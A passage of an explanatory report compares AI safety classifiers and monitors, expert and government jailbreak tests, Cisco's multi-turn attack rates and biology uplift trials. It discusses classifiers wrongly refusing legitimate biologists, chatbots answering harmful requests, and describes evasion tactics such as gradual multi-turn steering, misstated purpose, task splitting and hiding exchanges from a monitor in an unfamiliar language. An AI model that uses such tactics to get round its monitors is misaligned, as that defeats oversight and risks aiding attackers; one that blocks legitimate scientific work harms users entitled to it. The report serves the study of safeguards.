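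Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. The paper counts every request that the system flagged, whether harmless or not, though including the harmful ones changes the total little if attackers are as rare as the base-rate calculation assumes. The comparison with 0.38% is a bigger problem, because that figure was the increase over an unguarded model in a small sample of whole conversations, while 0.05% is a share of individual requests. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests than the final one.

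The overall refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about advanced biology, so a filter can often refuse biologists and still have a tiny overall rate. In a test on graduate-level biology questions in Anthropic's 2025 report, the company's classifiers had a false positive rate of 17.9%, which rose to 21.5% after retraining against new attacks. If one request in 1,000 were of this kind and the filter blocked a fifth of them, that would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Anthropic thinks more training examples of harmless advanced biology would probably help. The test used an earlier classifier, and the 2026 paper does not report how often the final system refuses scientists.

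Live traffic can mislead in other ways. A researcher who gives up on the model after several refusals is no longer counted. People who test the filter out of curiosity raise the refusal rate, though they are neither attackers nor frustrated customers.

### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also uses a low-compute filter to select conversations for a second filter that needs more compute, but its first filter selects them by subject. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, identifies the answer's risk category and blocks the answer if the risk is high. The first filter therefore only has to recognise the subject, not an attack, but it sends every biologist's conversation to the second stage.

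For Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it generates an answer. If they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the user sees only a short delay.

OpenAI reports the monitors' recall, meaning the share of high-risk cases they flag. For biology, recall was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for answers; for cybersecurity, it was 80.6% overall. OpenAI made the test set deliberately difficult, combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by its investigators, and synthetic examples. Recall on ordinary misuse could therefore be higher.

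The biology figures also show that a case that gets past the prompt check is more likely than average to get past the answer check. Together, the two checks missed 5.2% of cases. They would have missed about 1.3% if their misses were independent and their separate miss rates covered the same conversations.

Alongside these figures, OpenAI does not give the monitor's false alarm rate, the share of live requests blocked or the size of the test set. It says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that they can hinder harmless users. Without a false alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the additional blocking affects legitimate work.

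OpenAI does publish both errors for the model on its own, without the monitors. The table gives error rates from its biology tests.

| Model | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Severe-risk requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 5.7% |

Wrongful refusals fell sharply over three versions, while unsafe answers rose slightly. OpenAI can accept a little more risk from the model if it trusts the monitors to catch the extra unsafe answers, so the lack of a false alarm rate for the monitors matters more.

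SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested whether OpenAI's safeguarded models refuse harmful requests and allow harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. Its successor, Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Astra thus missed about half as many harmful requests but wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

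In the same document, OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI bases this claim on its own tests across many sensitive subjects. The claim could be true on average but not in biology, where SecureBio found that the stricter safeguards hindered legitimate users.

### A few questions in place of all harm

GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in OpenAI's test but 66.2% of the requests in SecureBio's. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations have different standards for which requests should be refused. OpenAI's test measures how well the monitor enforces OpenAI's own policy, which permits some requests that SecureBio would refuse. SecureBio has noted that the answers Sol gave varied considerably in risk, so the 66.2% figure doesn't mean that a third of the requests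 produced dangerous answers.

Anthropic's results depend just as much on the choice of questions. In the prototype test, 4 reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions and more than 30 on the easiest. Before deploying classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic ran them on three sets of biology questions. The classifiers blocked 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning, but 72.3% and 64.6% of two public benchmarks on hazardous biology. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the benchmarks, which deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions. Judging whether a filter works requires deciding which questions matter, and in most of these tests the developer made that decision for its own product.

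Sharma and colleagues use their test questions to estimate the effect on a real project. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and partial information otherwise. The 60% figure is the best result any tester achieved under the stricter standard. If a project has ten steps and each one needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent.

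Collections of old attacks present a different problem, because developers collect attacks that worked on their previous models. In one of OpenAI's tests without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology and Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI notes that it built the prompts to break earlier models, so Sol's low score was expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more credible, but nobody had yet adapted those attacks to Astra.

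Both companies have limited goals. OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and laborious to find, and Anthropic's standard requires significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. Anthropic also admits that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to break than the earlier ones it used in its large tests, because the deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false positives.

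Anthropic's case therefore depends on quick repairs as well as on the filter. To test such repairs, the company split about 16,000 attack prompts by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The same retraining raised false positives on biology questions to 21.5%, so repairs can also cause the filter to refuse more legitimate users.

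With repairs at this speed, Anthropic expected a publicly known and highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. That would badly disrupt an attacker who needs steady guidance for months, but it would not stop them completely. One day in five to ten is still 9 to 18 days in a three-month project, and a patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks available then would probably also make the model's answers worse. This was reasonable to expect in May 2025, but Zhu and colleagues have since found that the company's most capable models lose little accuracy when jailbroken.

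## Attempts by outside testers on deployed systems

Most of the evidence about safeguard classifiers comes from the companies that build them. Outside testers of commercial models include a British government institute, auditors who work for the US Congress, and Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Each of these three got harmful material out of every system it tried, but they differed in how much effort this took and in what they counted as success.

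### Expert hours for a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading AI models for risks to national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. To test safeguards, AISI staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

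These jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues found similar results for the most capable of Anthropic's models.

In its headline result, UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. It measured how long an expert needed to find a universal attack that got answers to a high proportion of requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than the expert to develop an attack like the second one.

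The expert broke the weaker system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the stronger one, so much of the 40-fold difference in time comes from having to devise an attack instead of looking one up. If someone had published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. The stronger system was still an improvement, because publicly known attacks apparently no longer worked on it.

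The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, so it can't show how fast safeguards are improving in general. Success here means only that the model complied. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a shorter summary, warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

UK AISI links the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, but does not separate the effects of each layer. The layers include new kinds of safety training, monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more work on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks.

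### Where protection remains weak

The same report describes much less progress elsewhere. Even within biological misuse, basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. UK AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences and which of its systems it chooses to give the best ones.

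Protection also varies within a single model. The institute's experts needed much more time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests to the same model. One reason is that a company may train a monitor for only one subject and rely on the model's own refusals for the others. The institute also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. Even within one subject, protection was incomplete, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

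Testers jailbroke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended commercial systems. Developers also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Hosted models can become easier to attack if the developer lets customers fine-tune them or use them without some of the usual safeguards.

UK AISI found only a weak relation between models' capability and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It compared the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often the attacks succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relation with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates. The competition concerned AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), so the result may not carry over exactly to questions about biology.

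A model's greater capability can even help an attacker evade safeguards. If the model understands a language or code that its monitor does not, the attacker and the model can converse in it unnoticed, a weakness that Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023. A developer that releases a more capable model with the same safeguards may therefore let attackers get better answers with no more effort.

### The GAO's covert test

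The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their makers. It released the results on 18 November 2026 in report GAO-27-108814. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the auditors chose the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and tested the consumer versions available that spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

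The GAO's experts helped choose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators assigned two platforms to each scenario at random. The GAO does not disclose the prompts or which platform produced which plan.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO's investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They then built the attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience.

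The auditors checked the plans through their own research, site visits and consultations with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists several errors in the plans, including a date that did not match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. The auditors changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and the GAO stresses that it did not assess whether a real attack would succeed.

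The GAO's limit of 12 hours and the seven hours in UK AISI's test measure different things. UK AISI timed the search for one technique that would work on many requests about biological misuse. The GAO's figure is an upper limit on the testing needed to get enough material for one plan, and its investigators did not need a universal jailbreak. The GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

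Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had the answers they wanted. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, which does little to stop a user who has already copied the answers, and the investigators could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

There were only four tests, one for each platform, and the GAO agrees that this is too few for statistical significance. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The tests therefore show that a persistent user could get round these safeguards, but not how often users would succeed. They also don't show which chatbot is safest, because the scenarios differed between platforms.

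### How much the chatbots contributed

OpenAI replied to the GAO that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what came from the investigators, their outside research and the GAO's own analysis. The GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack, and pointed to its description of its methods.

OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses and said that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). By that count, about 99% of the responses met the policies when judged individually. The investigators could still have found what they needed in those three, or pieced it together from answers that broke no rule. Glukhov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a user could split up a harmful task in this way.

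Kevin Walsh of the GAO described a similar discussion with one of the companies, which FedScoop does not name. The company's representatives said that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that his team had still obtained the information it wanted. A conversation can therefore give an attacker what they want even if very few of the individual responses count as failures. But someone without the investigators' experience might have got less from the same chatbots, or might not have noticed the errors.

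### The companies' replies

Anthropic raised the most important objection for judging the danger, which was that the GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot and so could not measure uplift. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, said it showed that the threat to public safety was no longer theoretical. The test does show that the safeguards failed, but not how much more dangerous the chatbots made anyone.

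Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). It said it uses several safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. But it could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company asking for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

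All four companies said they had improved their products since the test, and Google pointed out that the GAO had used earlier models. Google also cited its policy against generating content that enables dangerous activities, which it expects users to follow. The policy gives Google grounds to close an account, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to obey it.

OpenAI reran the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported generally more refusals and safer alternatives. Astra also refused the prompts behind the three responses that had broken OpenAI's policies. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. Replaying fixed requests also favours the newer model, because the GAO's investigators could choose each new request based on the last answer.

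SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it varies its moderation by account type and that the GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers lower risk than free or foreign ones. Treating accounts differently can spare legitimate customers some refusals, but an attacker in the United States could presumably get the more lenient treatment by paying for a subscription. SpaceXAI said it had since improved every layer of its technology, including the model's ability to refuse requests with hidden criminal intent.

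### Cisco's test of longer conversations

Many benchmarks give a model one harmful prompt and grade one answer. *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 report by Conley and Chang of Cisco, compares that method with attacks in which the tester adapts over several turns of a conversation. The report covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

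| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Among the 15 models, 88.30% was the highest multi-turn success rate and 7.89% the lowest. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-prompt rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

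The change in rate reflects more than the effect of persistence. An attacker allowed several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns should not make the same task harder. Yet success rates fell by 26 to 35 percentage points for all three Amazon models. The single prompts and the conversations probably differed in difficulty, subject matter or both, which could also explain some of the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4.

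The comparison between the two Grok configurations is cleaner because the model and the test stayed the same. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, which makes it work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks. Conley and Chang argue that developers should publish how such settings affect safety, since a customer who picks the faster mode may not know that it is much easier to jailbreak.

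OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full GPT-5.4. This fits UK AISI's finding that capability and robustness are weakly linked.

Small differences in the results mean little. Conley and Chang estimate the margin of error on each rate p with a standard approximation for n attacks:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If Cisco spread the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is then about 2.9 percentage points, so its underlying rate could plausibly be from 8% to 14%. Eight of the 15 models scored between 7.89% and 16.20%, and their order within that range is uncertain. The gap between that group and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

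### What the 88% covers

The 88.30% rate is for one configuration of one model, across many subjects. Cisco's prompts covered hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as well as violence. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded in 61.33% of 75 attempts about murder and 3.70% of 54 attempts about bomb threats. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, so Conley and Chang caution against treating the results as estimates of how often such failures happen in real use.

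Cisco's existing evaluation process graded each attempt pass or fail, based on whether the attacker had achieved the objective. Conley and Chang did not recheck these grades or describe how much of the grading people had done. Unlike the tests in which Anthropic counted important details, this measure does not show how useful a harmful answer was.

Cisco also tested the models through their programming interfaces, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have, so the rates don't show how often the same attacks would succeed against the companies' own chatbots. They are more relevant to a business building a service on one of these models and deciding what protection to add.

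Cisco sells a product for securing the AI applications that companies develop, described in its *Securing your AI installs using AI Defense* (2025), so it benefits when customers worry about unprotected models. That interest is a reason to want an outside check of the grading, though not to dismiss the results.

In July 2026, Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* described a different Cisco test, about biological weapons, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation. Cisco's researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations, and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The article gives no success rate, number of attempts or grading method, so it is evidence only that such bypasses are possible.

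Some coverage made the result look more precise than it was. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put an 88% success rate in the headline beside the biology finding. That number matches the May result across all subjects for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but Grok was not among the three chatbots in the reported biology test. No published evidence shows that 88% of attempts to get biological weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini succeed.

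### Why the tests give different impressions

The table sets UK AISI's expert tests and the GAO's covert test beside Cisco's May report.

| | UK AISI | GAO | Conley and Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testers** | Specialists in breaking safeguards | Government investigators using known kinds of jailbreak | Cisco's AI security team, with a curated set of attacks |
| **Target** | Leading systems, with the best-known result on biological misuse | Four consumer chatbots, on explosives and the electrical grid | 15 models, on many kinds of harmful content |
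| **Success** | A universal jailbreak, measured in expert time | Enough information for a plan that experts found largely viable | A pass or fail mark for each attack |
| **Access** | Partnership with developers | Consumer accounts, without the companies' knowledge | Programming interfaces, without a finished product's filters |

The GAO's two scenarios appear to fall outside the subjects that developers filter most strictly, so its success in spring 2026 does not rule out strong protection against biological misuse at the same companies. The result is also consistent with UK AISI's finding that safeguards against other harmful requests are often much easier to bypass.

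A covert test shows what an ordinary customer could obtain, and the company can't prepare for it. When testers cooperate with the company, weaknesses are easier to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, with rapid feedback so the company could fix what the testers found.

Cooperation can also reveal weaknesses that a short outside test might miss. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. Its experts found two software flaws that they first thought were useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, creating an attack that worked about half the time. The attack took over another user's session and was not a jailbreak, but understanding how a system works probably also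 helps testers of safeguards, because they can look for failures that involve several of its parts.

### Breakable, but harder to break

The evidence supports both the claim that every model can be jailbroken and the claim that the best safeguards have become much harder to break. These claims are compatible because a single jailbreak is enough to show that a model can be broken, however much work it took to find.

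A simple model shows how the claims fit together. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work and needs m hours on average. The chance of finding one within T hours is then

P(found within T hours) = 1 − e^(−T/m)

If UK AISI's two times, 10 minutes and seven hours, are averages, an expert with 40 hours to spend has a more than 99% chance of breaking either system. An expert who gives up after one hour still has a more than 99% chance of breaking the weaker system, but only about a 13% chance of breaking the stronger one. Professional testers would report that they had broken both, even though the second had become much safer against casual attackers.

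The model does not account for attackers sharing what they find. How long the protection lasts therefore also depends on how quickly the developer fixes a leaked weakness and whether the jailbreak's inventor has a reason to keep it secret.

None of these results includes a false positive rate for the systems under attack. Some of the extra work in UK AISI's comparison may therefore be due to a stricter threshold that also blocks more biologists, and a model could have a low attack success rate in Cisco's ranking because it refuses too many harmless requests.

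A safeguard that experts can break may still be worth having because it delays attackers. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders recognising a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it in practice. During that time, governments can strengthen their rules and defenders can put the same capability to good use. The buffer is limited because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. UK AISI cites external estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. An attacker who can't get past the best hosted safeguards may therefore only have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

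## Whether the guidance helps people: trials and misuse records

Skilled testers can get harmful material out of every major chatbot, but that doesn't establish that the material makes anyone more dangerous. Neither the GAO's test nor records of real misuse include a comparison group that could show whether it does. Uplift trials do, but their volunteers mean no harm, while the people in misuse records may well mean harm.

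### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, as in a drug trial, researchers assign volunteers at random, here to either a language model plus the internet or the internet alone. The volunteers usually have little training in the subject. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated, so if the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely reason.

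Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a safe task that calls for some of the same skills. It may be a written plan, a set of questions or practical work in a laboratory. Graders then mark the results, preferably without knowing who had the model. One common way to report the outcome is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate with the internet alone

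A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice as many people succeeded. The ratio doesn't show how common success was, since rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that used real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers gave the other 76 only the internet and blocked every AI tool they knew of for that group.

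The tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The stand-in was a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

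The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
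| A typical task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

Hardly anyone in either group completed the sequence, and slightly fewer did so with the models. The models may have helped people grow cells, a task that the group with the models also finished about six days sooner. This evidence is suggestive at best. Hong and colleagues compared success on four tasks, and if the tasks were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. The difference is clearer among people who attended regularly, but excluding dropouts weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

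The 1.42 figure comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after the trial, pooling all five tasks because so few people had finished the hard ones. This statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at least a little with a typical task. The researchers also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models had got that far. People with a language model seem to have started more tasks and progressed further, even though they did not complete the whole sequence more often.

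One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell language models. Each funder had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The advance registration and blind assessment limit how far the Forum's commercial interest could have influenced the result.

### What the result rules out

The trial was much harder than its designers expected. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In both cases, the models would slightly more than double the success rate. A doubling is well inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect.

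Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. The chance would have been 73% for an increase to about 17%.

The trial does rule out a large absolute gain. A standard calculation from the counts puts the largest plausible increase at about 7 percentage points, whereas the designers had planned for more than 21. Eight weeks with mid-2025 models did not make most novices able to do this work. A 7-point increase would mean less than one extra success among ten would-be attackers but 70 among a thousand, so how reassuring the result is depends on how many people try.

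The safety classifiers were off during the trial, so its results show what the models could do for a novice, not what a jailbreak yields. Someone misusing the public versions would also have had to find a jailbreak, which might have made the answers less accurate. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which participants did not. But the trial may understate what a more skilled user could achieve, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. The models are also more than a year old, so the trial gives no direct evidence about those of 2026.

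### Planning exercises and written tests

In earlier trials, participants produced written work. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an exercise by RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which about 12 teams of researchers role-played planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Eight of the teams, chosen at random, had a language model as well as the internet. Judges scored the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 64% of the time.

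RAND published that result in January 2024, and it is now mostly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and a dozen teams are too few to detect a modest effect. But the teams had to get past the models' refusals, so the exercise came closer than the laboratory trial to measuring what a jailbreak yields. OpenAI also published a trial in 2024. Hong and colleagues classify both it and RAND's as studies of text-based planning and information retrieval.

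Anthropic has run its own trials of attack planning and uses such evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against weapons development. Anthropic describes this as a precaution prompted by its models' improving results, which is a weaker claim than saying it had shown that the model would help somebody build a weapon.

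The clearest positive result comes from Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices worked on eight sets of written problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had results on four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than them on three.

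### Why laboratory work shows a smaller effect

The ratio of 4.16 is for accuracy on questions and the ratio of 1.42 is for completing practical tasks, so dividing one by the other would not be meaningful. The difference is still large enough to need explaining.

One reason is that a model can do most of a written task itself. Zhang found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so novices could often have done better by handing in the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's instructions by hand. Some of the necessary skills are tacit, meaning that people learn them by watching and practising. Examples are keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

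Novices also have trouble noticing a wrong answer. When participants in the trial had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The group with models first requested materials sooner than the group without them, but asked for the correct ones about as often. An expert might have spotted the mistakes and asked the model again. By the last week, participants with models thought them less helpful than in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that one would have helped.

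Repeated attempts can also shrink the relative advantage a model gives. Suppose one attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time without a model and 40% of the time with one, a fourfold difference. After ten independent attempts, 65% of people without the model and 99% of those with it would have succeeded at least once, a ratio of only about 1.5. A trial that allows weeks of attempts would therefore show a smaller relative advantage than a written test that accepts one final answer.

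Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly better at growing cells, so a lack of use can't be the whole explanation.

These explanations imply that the two kinds of trial apply to different attackers. The laboratory result better indicates how much someone with no practical training would gain. Someone who already has practical skill and a laboratory, and lacks only particular knowledge, may gain closer to what the written tests show, though neither kind of trial measured such a person directly.

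### The open-weight baseline

All these trials compare a model with the internet alone, but people now have another alternative, an open-weight model without working safeguards. If that model is available to an attacker anyway, jailbreaking a hosted chatbot adds only what the open one lacks:

added risk = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success with the best alternative)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of success with the internet, 8% with an unguarded open-weight model and 9% with a jailbroken commercial one. The jailbreak adds 4 percentage points over the internet but only 1 over the open-weight model.

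Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says her team tested several open-weight models in a recent study and found that the models were quite comparable in ability to the leading ones and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. She thinks many capable actors could obtain a strong model this way. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 popular open-weight models in another study could be modified to get round their protections.

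Some models hardly need modifying to remove refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On biology and cybersecurity tasks, the model was only months behind two leading commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive cyber tasks, while Claude refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

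For a jailbreak to help someone cause harm, the model must give good answers as well as agree to answer. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests and a modified version without safeguards scored about 3. The organisation says the score doesn't show whether a person could act on the answers. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, with 8 billion parameters, so even without safeguards it may contain little information that would help someone build a weapon.

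The main objection to using open-weight models as the baseline is that they trail commercial models by months. If a new commercial model is the first to give a novice real help with a weapon, jailbreaking it adds the most danger before open-weight models catch up.

The maker of an open-weight model could also make this argument in reverse, saying that the model adds little danger because attackers can jailbreak a commercial one. If both kinds of developer reason this way, each can treat the other's weakness as a reason to do nothing, although the danger would fall if both improved.

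One possible improvement is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at modelling viruses without harming their performance on other proteins, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. If the method worked as well for chatbots, open-weight models would offer attackers less, so jailbreaking a commercial model that still had the knowledge would add more to what they could already get.

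Guerra also warns that information is only part of the problem. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't by themselves slow a state with a weapons programme.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

Trials test what volunteers can do with a model, so evidence of what people try to do with one has to come from the records of real services. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of such records at OpenAI on 25 July 2026 (date from CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to make biological weapons and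 poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said even high school biology students could follow.

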